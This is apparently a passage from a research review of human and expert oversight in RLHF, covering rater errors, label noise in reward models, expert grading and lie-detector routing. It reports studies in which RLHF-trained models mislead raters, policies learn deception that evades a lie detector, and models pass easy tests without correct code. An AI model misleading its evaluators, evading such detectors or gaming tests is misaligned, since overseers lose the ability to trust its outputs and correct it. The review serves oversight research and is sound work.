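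Kirchner and colleagues also found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder for people to check. For programs, Wen and colleagues instead found that raters became better calibrated after such training. Rewarding only correctness may keep a model from learning to mislead, but it does not encourage clear solutions.

### Haste, lack of skill or persuasion

Raters in these experiments could have failed because they were rushed, didn't know enough, or were persuaded by the output. Each cause needs a different remedy. Developers can give rushed raters more time, but this may not help raters who don't know enough to judge the output.

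The same pool of raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF under the same time limit, so the rise of 18 to 24 percentage points in the false positive rate must come from the outputs. But raters had already approved 30 to 47 percent of the wrong outputs before RLHF. Haste, lack of skill and the model's arguments before RLHF could all have contributed to those errors, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

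Time pressure probably mattered on the reading task. Readers used all of their three minutes, and untimed readers had been able to answer the same questions from the same passages. However, the untimed readers had not seen an argument for the wrong answer, and nobody has tested whether people without a time limit would resist such arguments.

Longer sessions did not solve the problem in an experiment with harder questions. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants spent about seven minutes per question and could cross-examine a GPT-3.5 model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on three.

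People were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking with the model, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting its initial answer. When that answer was wrong, they reached the right one in only 72 of 192 cases. Even this overstates how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 of the 192 cases (21 percent), people drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them.

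In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Extra time can therefore make raters more confident in a mistaken approval. But the questions in this experiment were very different from questions about a passage the rater has in hand, so we can't infer from this result how ten more minutes would have affected the readers in the earlier study.

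Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, provide some evidence about raters' skill. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer, and paid a bonus for every correct judgment. Half the answers were wrong. Before seeing the answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem.

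Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80 percent of the time. Those who needed more time or had no idea were right about 47 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. This gap is much larger than the effect of any explanation. It probably overstates the effect of skill, though, because people tend to recognize the solutions to easier problems.

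The same experiment also tested persuasion, because different groups saw different explanations.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| An explanation in its favor | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. An explanation in favor of an answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points and of right ones by almost 14, so it helped people tell them apart. They also write that only arguments on both sides improved this ability, but people shown the model's full reasoning distinguished right from wrong answers just as well. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, differences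 of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

The models that wrote these explanations were not trained in this experiment to defend wrong answers, so the small effect is compatible with the large one that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF. An ordinary explanation of a wrong answer may contain mistakes that people notice, and training against a flawed reward can remove them.

To separate haste from persuasion, researchers would need to vary both with the same questions. Suppose that raters approved wrong answers at these invented rates:

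| | Three minutes | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 40% | 10% |
| Answer with the trained model's argument | 65% | 15% |

Here the argument adds 25 points when raters are rushed and only five when they aren't, so more time would be an effective remedy. If the last figure were 55 percent, the argument would mislead even raters who had time, and developers would need better evidence or more knowledgeable people. Running the same test with specialists would show how much skill matters. Wen and colleagues measured only the bottom-left cell. Their comparison before training comes close to the cell above it, but those raters also saw an argument, though a less convincing one. The researchers list raters of different ability as a question for later work.

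For programs, the comparison should also vary the tests. A rater with unlimited time who writes only two or three simple tests may still approve the same broken program. Giving some raters a set of harder tests would show whether raters missed the flaw because they lacked time or because they lacked a way to expose it.

A study meant to guide adjudication would also have to vary what raters know about the outputs. Participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment knew that the model was usually right, which gave them a reason to defer to it. An adjudicator knows that a search has flagged the output as suspicious, so they would probably approve fewer bad outputs but also reject more good ones. None of these experiments measured the size of either effect.

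## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Suppose a reward model scores an adversarial output two points above a decent response to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.13 if a rater is fooled and marks the adversarial output as chosen, and about 2.13 if the rater notices the flaw and marks the output as rejected.

Many methods for cleaning preference data treat a high loss as a sign of a labeling error. A filter that discards high-loss pairs would therefore keep the wrong label here and discard the right one. *Preference VLM* (2025), which gets most of its labels from an AI model, sends uncertain cases to people and flips the labels with the highest loss. That rule would replace the right label for this pair with a wrong one.

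Without a filter, a right label initially changes the scores more than a wrong one. The size of each label's effect is proportional to $1 - \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. When the adversarial output leads by about 2 points, this factor is 0.88 for a right label and 0.12 for a wrong one, so one right label outweighs about seven wrong ones. This advantage shrinks as the lead shrinks. If 65 percent of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the effects balance when the adversarial output still leads by $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ points, so retraining reduces the reward model's error but still leaves the adversarial output with the higher score.

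### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people and AI judges notice when someone misreports their choice, and then measured what wrong labels do to reward models.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After four of the choices, participants saw the response they had rejected, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why they had selected it. They pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91 percent. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four.

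One participant compared answers on why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose one about the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91 percent probably overstates how many people were deceived. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that this was not the response they had selected. In about a third of all swaps, the explanation fit the response the participant had originally chosen, which suggests that some participants remembered it. The swaps came after the choice, so they don't show whether the choice was right. But they suggest that asking raters to explain a recorded label is a poor way to catch recording errors.

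Wu then told fifteen AI judges, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33 percent of the time. Some judges apparently relied on rereading their own explanations to catch the error. When the judges had given a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent.

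Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated the judge's choice but called the other response much better and asked it to reconsider, the median judge switched its choice 91.4 percent of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges because a coding error invalidated the test for two. Developers who use an AI adjudicator should therefore avoid telling it which verdict they expect.

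Wu also reports that judges accepted false claims more often when their original preference was weak. However, the experiment counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label. A judge can disagree with that label and still be confident, so the result is thin evidence that swaps mostly affect close calls.

### Random errors

Wu trained two kinds of reward model on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. The average score margin between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3 percent of labels were flipped for the 86-million-parameter model, and when 32.6 percent were flipped for the 2-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels flipped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

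Random label errors can shrink the margin between two responses without changing which one the reward model scores higher. If 90 percent of raters prefer one response, the model learns a margin of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random reduces the preferred response's share to $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The margin falls to 1.05, about half its original size, but the preferred response still scores higher.

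A smaller margin is not very worrying by itself, since a developer could double all the scores. The changes in ranking are more serious. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed about 20 percent of the preferences it had learned from the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, this implies that about 12 percent of test pairs went from right to wrong and 8 percent went from wrong to right, changes that partly offset each other in the accuracy figure.

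The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 percent of them flipped. Wrong labels may therefore make it easier for a policy to raise its score by writing longer responses.

Other work confirms that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark, fell only from 84.3 to 75.7 percent when half the training labels were arbitrary. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the scaling trend stayed much the same when random noise changed 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels, though the researchers suspect that more data is needed for the noise to average out.

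Averaging works when labeling errors are random because the right label stays in the majority for every kind of pair. If most labels on one kind of output are wrong, more data of the same sort increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

### Errors on the hardest pairs

Wu also flipped 30 percent of the labels selectively, either on the pairs with the largest score margins (the easiest) or on those with the smallest (the hardest). Flipping the easiest pairs reversed 23 percent of the smaller model's preferences, while flipping the hardest reversed 40 percent. That is nearly as many as the 44 percent reversed by flipping half of all labels at random, which left the model with no usable information. The larger model showed the same pattern.

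Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. The loss formula supports this for correct labels. A pair the model already ranks correctly by three points pushes on the scores with a strength of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a tie. Easy pairs may also be more redundant. Many pairs in a dataset can teach a model to prefer a polite reply to an insult, but a subtle difference may appear only in hard pairs, so flipping their labels leaves few correct labels to counteract the wrong ones.

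This explanation is probably incomplete. A flipped easy pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.95, almost twice that of a flipped tie, so the same formula could imply that flipping easy pairs does more damage. If the test pairs resembled the training pairs, reversing every hard pair would change only 30 percent of preferences, so the damage must have spread to pairs whose labels Wu had not flipped. Both models were small and learned from the same dataset, so the result needs replication.

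Adversarial pairs may resemble the hard ones in that raters are more likely to mislabel them and the rest of the data may contain few examples of the same flaw to correct the mistake. But the reward model gives the two responses in a hard pair similar scores, while in an adversarial pair it scores the worse response much higher. Developers who ranked pairs by the size of this margin would therefore count many adversarial pairs as easy.

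Flipping 30 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF makes about 48,000 of them wrong, whereas Bukharin and colleagues added only about 1,000 adversarial pairs to their training data. If all of those pairs were mislabeled, they would make up about 0.6 percent of a dataset the size of HH-RLHF. Accuracy on ordinary pairs would barely change, but the reward model could still learn to favor the kind of bad output those pairs contain.

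### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To test whether reward models trained on wrong labels lead to worse outputs, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected responses. When the selecting model was also trained on the original labels, the selected responses scored 0.335 higher on average than a random response. This gain shrank as more labels were wrong, and was about zero when 50 percent were wrong.

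The score each reward model gave its pick kept rising as it chose from more responses, even when half its labels were wrong. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but it would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the labels are good.

The gain of 0.335 is somewhat inflated because the picker and the grader learned from the same labels. For the same reason, the test cannot detect errors already present in HH-RLHF. There may be many such errors, since participants in the swapping experiment agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1 percent of the time. Wu did not train a policy against the corrupted models.

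### What to do with doubtful labels

Developers can drop doubtful pairs, train on divided votes, collect more votes or adjust the loss to allow for errors. The table shows what the earlier adversarial output's two-point lead would become if 65 percent of the labels on outputs like it were wrong and training fit the labels exactly.

| Treatment | Lead of the bad output |
|---|---|
| Drop the pairs | About 2, as before |
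| Train on every vote, or on the vote share | 0.62 |
| Train on the majority of very many votes | Grows without limit |
| Correct for a 20 percent error rate on all pairs | 1.10 |
| Correct for the true 65 percent rate on these pairs | The good response wins |

Correcting for a uniform 20 percent is worse than making no correction, because it treats the minority of labels as the mistakes.

Dropping pairs works well when errors are random. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models together, with each choosing low-loss pairs for the other to learn from. With 40 percent of labels flipped at random, this method reached 74.4 percent accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 64.4 percent for ordinary training and 67.6 percent for a model that filtered pairs by its own loss. Zhang, Jing and colleagues explain that a model filtering by its own loss tends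 to keep pairs that match its existing errors. For an adversarial output, a second model can help if it is not fooled, but if both models are fooled, both will discard the right label.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets without adding random errors. The most consistent method checked each label against six public reward models and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with the label. Policies trained on the remaining data earned a higher average reward on all four datasets. Flipping the same labels instead lowered the reward on three of the four. When Yeh and Li inspected some of the suspicious pairs, they found many vague prompts, which flipping can't fix, and some labels that were already correct.

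The study had no ground truth for the labels, so it used another reward model and GPT-4o to grade the policies. If these graders shared an error with the six voting models, removing labels that contradicted the error would have looked like an improvement. Voting by reward models is therefore reasonable for cleaning ordinary data but risky for adjudicated adversarial pairs, where a human label is most valuable when it contradicts the models.

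Training on the vote share (soft labels) records how much people disagreed but not why. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can represent a divided vote only by shrinking the margin between the two scores, so it can't distinguish two similar responses from two that people have strong but opposing preferences between. The paper's model therefore predicts both an average score and a variance for each response.

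Votes on pairs are not enough to determine both the averages and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted vote unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labeling whether each response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. This improved results on four datasets with several votes per pair. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, which may share the raters' errors. The method also assumes that the expected vote share reflects real preferences, which is false when most raters have missed an error.

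Two studies outside reward modeling suggest further limits to soft labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), soft labels helped models match annotators on contested Arabic comments about sexism but made them worse on unanimous ones. The models were also poor at identifying which comments were contested. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), training on individual votes worked better than training on their average when each image had only a few votes. A panel of three or five adjudicators would have the same problem, since its vote share is a very rough estimate.

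More votes make that estimate more precise. *RRC* (2026) found that adding votes from an AI reward model steadily improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but it did not test human votes. Extra votes of either kind cannot remove an error that most voters share. Adding more pairs may not help either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported almost no improvement from adding 12 million unchecked pairs, but steady gains from a process that started with fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs.

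Many methods for correcting the loss assume random errors at a fixed rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, includes a test on images of digits in which 10 to 40 percent of the labels were flipped at random. These methods can fail even when errors are random. In experiments by Zhang, Jing and colleagues, two of them, cDPO and rDPO, helped on average when 20 percent of labels were flipped but not when 40 percent were.

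In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimated a separate label error rate for each pair of responses. Their method can reverse a label if the estimated rate exceeds one half. They tested it on policies trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Before training, they flipped labels based on the responses' length, how predictable their text was, and how clearly the model preferred one to the other. With 40 percent of labels flipped, their method ranked 70.8 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 53.9 percent for cDPO and 47.7 percent for rDPO.

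The researchers gave the correction only the lengths, and it worked even though other factors also determined the errors. But length was one of those factors, and there may be no feature as simple that distinguishes an invented court case from a real one. The method also estimates where the errors are partly from the model's own early preferences. If the model already favors an adversarial output, the method may treat the raters' rejections of that output as errors, which is also a problem with filtering by loss.

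One remedy is to measure some of the errors directly. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that error rates specific to each response generally can't be recovered from the unreliable labels alone, so it estimates them using clean labels for 5 percent of the training data. In simulations where the error rate depended on the response, the resulting reward model achieved an $R^2$ (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) of 0.343 on one dataset. A model trained with a single error rate for all responses scored 0.100, and one trained without any correction scored −0.187.

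Pan and colleagues label single responses as good (1) or bad (0), so their correction applies directly to an adjudicator's verdict. If $r$ is the verdict, $\mu$ is the share of good responses that raters reject and $\nu$ is the share of bad ones they approve, the corrected label is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

If raters reject 20 percent of good outputs and approve 65 percent of bad ones, as in the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, the correction counts each approval as 2.33 and each rejection as −4.33. These values average 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, so the correction can work even when raters approve most bad outputs.

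However, a single verdict gives developers very little information. They would need about 40 independent verdicts on similar bad outputs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.5, which is half the distance between the values for good and bad outputs. They would also need accurate estimates of the raters' error rates. If they believed that raters approved 55 percent of bad outputs when the true rate was 65 percent, the corrected average for bad outputs would be 0.4 instead of 0.

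The clean labels therefore have to cover the adversarial outputs. If a dataset contained 1,000 of these, a random 5 percent sample would include only about 50, spread over many kinds of flaw. Developers would learn more by putting the same effort into clean labels for suspected adversarial outputs, including those that raters approved.

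## Expert review: accuracy, agreement and cost

To correct for raters' errors, developers need some labels that are nearly always right, and they usually ask experts for them. AI-written mathematical proofs are a good test of how reliable experts are, because a proof is either valid or not, and the invalid ones are often polished.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) asked research mathematicians to write problems in their own fields and grade AI solutions without knowing which model had written each one. A flawed solution often had just one bad step, such as an extra assumption that made the problem much easier. The models presented these steps confidently, for instance by claiming that they followed from a "well-known result", and almost never wrote that they were stuck. Different models sometimes took the same wrong shortcut, so a reader who compared their solutions could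 take the agreement as evidence that the step was correct.

### How often experts agree

The mathematicians scored each solution from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To test how reliable the scores were, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade solutions to 43 of the questions, which produced 144 comparisons between two graders. The two gave the same score in 56.2 percent of the comparisons and differed by at most one point in 89.6 percent.

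Schmitt and colleagues describe this as high agreement, but graders who picked one of the four scores at random would differ by at most one point 62.5 percent of the time. An adjudicator also has to decide whether an output is right or wrong, and a single point can separate a complete proof from an incomplete one.

The graders also answered yes-or-no questions about each solution.

| Question | Agreement between graders |
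|---|---|
| Is the final result correct? | 93.7% |
| Does it invent facts or references? | 74.4% |
| Does it contain a calculation error? | 70.4% |
| Is the logic wrong? | 66.7% |

How good 66.7 percent agreement is depends on how often graders said a solution had faulty logic. If each grader had said so at random for 40 percent of solutions, the rate for one of the weaker models, they would have agreed 52 percent of the time. At 20 percent, they would have agreed 68 percent of the time, slightly more than the real graders did.

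Some disagreements arose because the second grader knew less about the topic than the problem's author did. These graders sometimes rejected a good proof because they didn't know that a result it cited exists and applies. In the hardening loop, this mistake would label a good response as bad in the training data, so an expert from a neighboring field may not know enough to grade these responses.

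Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, asked 13 judges for a simpler verdict, whether a proof was correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They labeled 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly for high-school competition problems. They received written guidelines on which omissions to tolerate.

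Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3 percent of the proofs. An abstention rule is sensible because guesses can't be told apart from other labels once they are in a dataset. But it can remove the hardest cases, which in adjudication may be the outputs developers most need to understand.

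Two judges graded about 10 percent of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of these. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not have prevented them.

### Two experts can make the same mistake

From the agreement rate, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If two judges err independently with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

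$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives an error rate of about 5 percent. However, the judges had similar backgrounds, and for most of the project they could read an AI-written summary of each proof's possible problems. Both are reasons to expect two judges to sometimes miss the same problem.

Suppose some proofs contain a flaw that every judge misses, and the judges err independently on the rest. Each row below is then consistent with the observed agreement of 90.4 percent.

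| Proofs with a flaw that every judge misses | Error rate of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 25% |

We can therefore use agreement to work out the lowest possible error rate, but not the actual one. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate, or 4.8 percent here. Finding the mistakes they share requires new evidence, which the auditors of Humanity's Last Exam got by searching published research.

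Dekoninck and colleagues nevertheless use 90.4 percent as the human accuracy figure when comparing people with AI judges. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 90.8 percent with a majority vote over five. These figures fairly compare how often each agrees with a human label, but they don't establish that GPT-5 judges proofs as accurately as people do, because GPT-5 and the human judges will both score well if they miss the same flaws.

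Experts do seem to be worth having, based on these figures. About 57 percent of the proofs were incorrect. If the judges' only mistakes were overlooked errors, made independently, each judge approved about 9 percent of the incorrect proofs. The timed raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved 30 to 70 percent of wrong outputs. But the tasks were very different, and nobody had selected the proofs for their ability to fool a judge.

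### Adding a third grader

A common way to settle disagreements is to bring in a third expert. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) did this in *QEDBench* for AI-written proofs of 272 university mathematics problems. They recruited 48 people with PhD-level training and gave each person problems from areas in which that person had published. Two people graded each proof independently whenever possible, and a third decided if they disagreed.

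If each grader is independently wrong about a yes-or-no verdict 5 percent of the time, the first two will disagree on 9.5 percent of proofs. After the third grader settles these disagreements, about 0.7 percent of the final verdicts will be wrong. Having three people grade every proof and taking the majority would give the same result but take 3 readings per proof instead of about 2.1.

The procedure cannot catch mistakes that the first two graders share, because the third grader sees only the proofs on which they disagree. To find shared mistakes, developers would also have to recheck a sample of the proofs on which the first two agree.

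The grading took more than 1,000 hours. Each problem had five AI solutions, so experts spent about 44 minutes on each proof, for late-undergraduate or early-graduate material. At this rate, grading 1,000 suspected adversarial outputs would take more than 700 hours.

Gonzalez and colleagues used the experts' verdicts to test seven AI judges. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2 percent. But it passed 39.6 percent of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3 percent of those they had passed. These errors partly canceled out, so its overall pass rate understates how often it disagreed with the experts. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the least lenient of the seven, passed 38 percent of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8 percent. An adjudication process that relied on these judges would have approved many bad proofs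 that human experts could recognize.

### Work with no single right answer

Experts agree less when quality is partly a matter of taste. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks. Other people from the same occupations then ranked the finished work without being told whether a person or a model had produced it.

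The expert graders agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, and an AI grader trained to imitate them agreed with them 66 percent of the time. If we ignore ties, two people choosing at random would agree on about half of the comparisons, so the experts did clearly better than chance but were far from unanimous.

The experts considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, so the 71 percent may reflect both differences of taste and mistakes that only one expert noticed. Adjudicators could separate the two by answering narrower questions before giving an overall preference. For example, the attorneys behind RewardHackBench could look up whether a cited court case exists.

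Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs per model for each of 220 tasks and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Evaluating one model therefore took roughly 2,000 hours of expert time or more. They released the AI grader because expert grading takes so long, but they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

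### What it takes to train raters

Developers could also train ordinary raters to do expert work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what this cost in a project where people corrected AI-written descriptions of short videos. Annotators had to recognize about 200 visual features, including subtle ones such as whether the camera moves forward or zooms in.

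A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy on exams with unfamiliar videos. This training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason the first release covered only about 4,000 videos. More than 600 people applied. About 20 worked on descriptions, and about eight of these became reviewers, who checked the others' work.

Annotators lost part of their pay for errors and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Reviewers earned $15 to $35 per set of ten videos, with more for sets that contained more errors. This incentive rewarded a thorough search but could also tempt reviewers to "correct" good work, so annotators could appeal and managers made random checks.

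The second check seems to have been valuable. Cen and colleagues trained a model to tell which of two descriptions fit a video better. It was right 73.1 percent of the time when trained on annotators' unreviewed corrections and 89.8 percent when trained on reviewed ones. The gap is large, though the test data had gone through the same review, which may have favored the model trained on reviewed corrections.

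Showing people labeled examples is much cheaper than training them for months, but it may not help. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave seven computer science graduate students a model's written reasoning about harmful requests and asked them to predict whether its answers would be safe. The students who could first study 100 labeled examples did worse on the 60 test items than those who had seen none.

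The annotators' comments in interviews suggested they had learned superficial cues, such as the length of the reasoning. One said that studying the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. There were only seven annotators, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to who was in them. The task was also unusual, because the reasoning was often misleading.

However, adjudicators could make the same mistake. If the known adversarial outputs are mostly repeated prompts and patches of gibberish, a rater who studies them may learn to look for those and check less carefully when they are absent. The video annotators had definitions, decision rules, repeated exams and someone to ask about difficult cases, whereas Chan and colleagues gave their annotators little beyond the task instructions and the examples.

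### Sending only some outputs to experts

Routing reserves scarce expert time for selected outputs and leaves the rest to ordinary raters or automatic labels. Developers can select the outputs using a cheap signal, such as disagreement between reward models, a rater's own doubts or the verdict of an AI judge.

AI judges can be very cheap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested several on solutions to olympiad problems that human experts had already graded, giving each judge a correct solution for reference. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, cost $0.0016 per solution and agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdicts about as often as Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $0.162.

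Three cheap judges made the fewest false passes when all three had to approve a solution. Even then, human graders had failed about one in seven of the solutions the judges passed. We calculate from Grayzel's figures that the judges would pass about 310 of every 1,000 solutions, including 45 that the human graders had failed. If developers accepted these passes and sent the other 690 solutions to experts, they would save less than a third of the experts' time.

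The judges would probably do worse on outputs from an adversarial search. Grayzel also cautions that agreement with human grades is not verification, and doesn't claim that the results extend to judging without a reference solution.

A routing signal is most useful if it catches the outputs that ordinary raters miss. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspects, 400 are bad and raters approve 260 of these. If a signal flags 270 of the 400 and experts judge every flagged output correctly, the raters see only the other 130 bad outputs. They approve about 85 of these if the flags are unrelated to what fools raters. But if the signal flags all 140 that the raters would have rejected anyway, it catches only 130 of the 260 that fool them, and they approve the remaining 130.

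Raters' own doubts are probably a less useful signal for choosing which answers an expert should review, because that method would miss wrong answers that raters approve with full confidence, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' study did.

### Lie detectors as a routing signal

A signal from inside the model might catch outputs that look fine to a reader. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this idea in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* with a lie detector, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether a response is deceptive.

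Researchers created about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one prompt, an app's records show that a glitch made the app recommend unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive response is that nothing unusual has happened.

Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5 percent of the data, using the true labels in place of expert labels. For the rest, they simulated an expensive labeler who prefers the truth and a cheap one who prefers the lie. The expensive labeler reviewed the responses that the detector flagged, and the cheap one handled everything else. Cundy and Gleave then trained the policy on the resulting labels, in some cases through a reward model.

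In the simulation, a truthful response was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie that it caught was worth −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would choose an undetected lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time and a detected one about 12 percent of the time. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies and the policy can't tell which ones it will catch, the average value of lying is

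$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This is less than the value of telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a policy that found a kind of lie the detector always misses could still earn 2 for each such lie. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their method leaves this incentive in place.

Whether policies became honest depended on how accurate the detector was, how much the policy could explore during training, and how strongly it was penalized for moving away from its starting point. Policies that learned from a fixed set of responses gave deceptive answers less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. Policies that generated their own responses and learned from a reward model's scores, as in ordinary RLHF, became honest if the detection rate or the penalty was high enough. Otherwise, they could learn to deceive without being flagged, and in some runs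 more than 85 percent of their responses were deceptive.

After such training, few flags could mean either that the policy is honest or that the detector no longer detects its lies. To tell which, Cundy and Gleave had a separate AI judge compare the policy's responses with the facts in the prompt. A developer would likewise need experts to read some of the outputs that the detector did not flag.

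*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. With a detector that caught 99 percent of the lies in the training data, the share of responses that were deceptive and unflagged fell from 34 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14 percent for a 405-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but part of the improvement arose because the larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began.

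They also tried detectors trained on data that differed from the task data, as a developer might have to. These detectors still kept undetected deception fairly low, especially when they caught at least 90 percent of lies, but they raised more false alarms. With the Qwen models, detectors that caught 90 percent of lies also flagged more than 30 percent of truthful responses. If 5 percent of responses were deceptive, the experts would have to read about a third of all responses, and only about 14 percent of those would be deceptive.

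A cheaper version of the method rejects every flagged response without asking an expert. It led to similar levels of undetected deception in these experiments. If it were used to harden a reward model, however, each false alarm would label a truthful response as bad. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not measure how their training affected the models' other abilities, so these wrong labels could have done damage that the deception rate doesn't measure.

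Both studies used simulated labelers, and every comparison paired a truthful response with a lie that contradicted information in the prompt. Many adversarial outputs are probably not lies in this sense. Schmitt and colleagues, for example, found no evidence that the models knew about the mistakes in their proofs. A lie detector may miss a wrong answer if the model does not represent it as false.

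### Where a machine can replace the expert

A program can check some outputs without an expert. With short mathematical answers, the main difficulty is recognizing when two different expressions are equivalent. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare models' answers with the correct ones, and it disagreed with human graders on 9 of 800 solutions. They used human experts to grade complete proofs for their main results, because a correct answer can rest on flawed reasoning.

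One problem from Schmitt and colleagues shows how this can happen. The task was to find a formula that counts certain graphs for every value of a number $g$. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three counts, then asserted without justification that the formula was quadratic, when the count grows roughly as the cube of $g$. The model would have been marked right if only its count at $g = 3$ had been checked. The benchmark also tested the count at $g = 10{,}000$, which exposes the wrong formula.

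Models differ a lot in how often their correct answers come with valid arguments. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 gave correct answers about equally often. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by only 8 percent, but o3's fell by almost 30 percent.

Unit tests have a similar weakness, because they check a program only on the inputs someone thought to include. The policy in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment learned to pass the two easiest tests without writing correct programs more often. A larger and harder set of tests would catch more of these errors, but it would not show whether the code is readable or whether the task description left out something the user needed.

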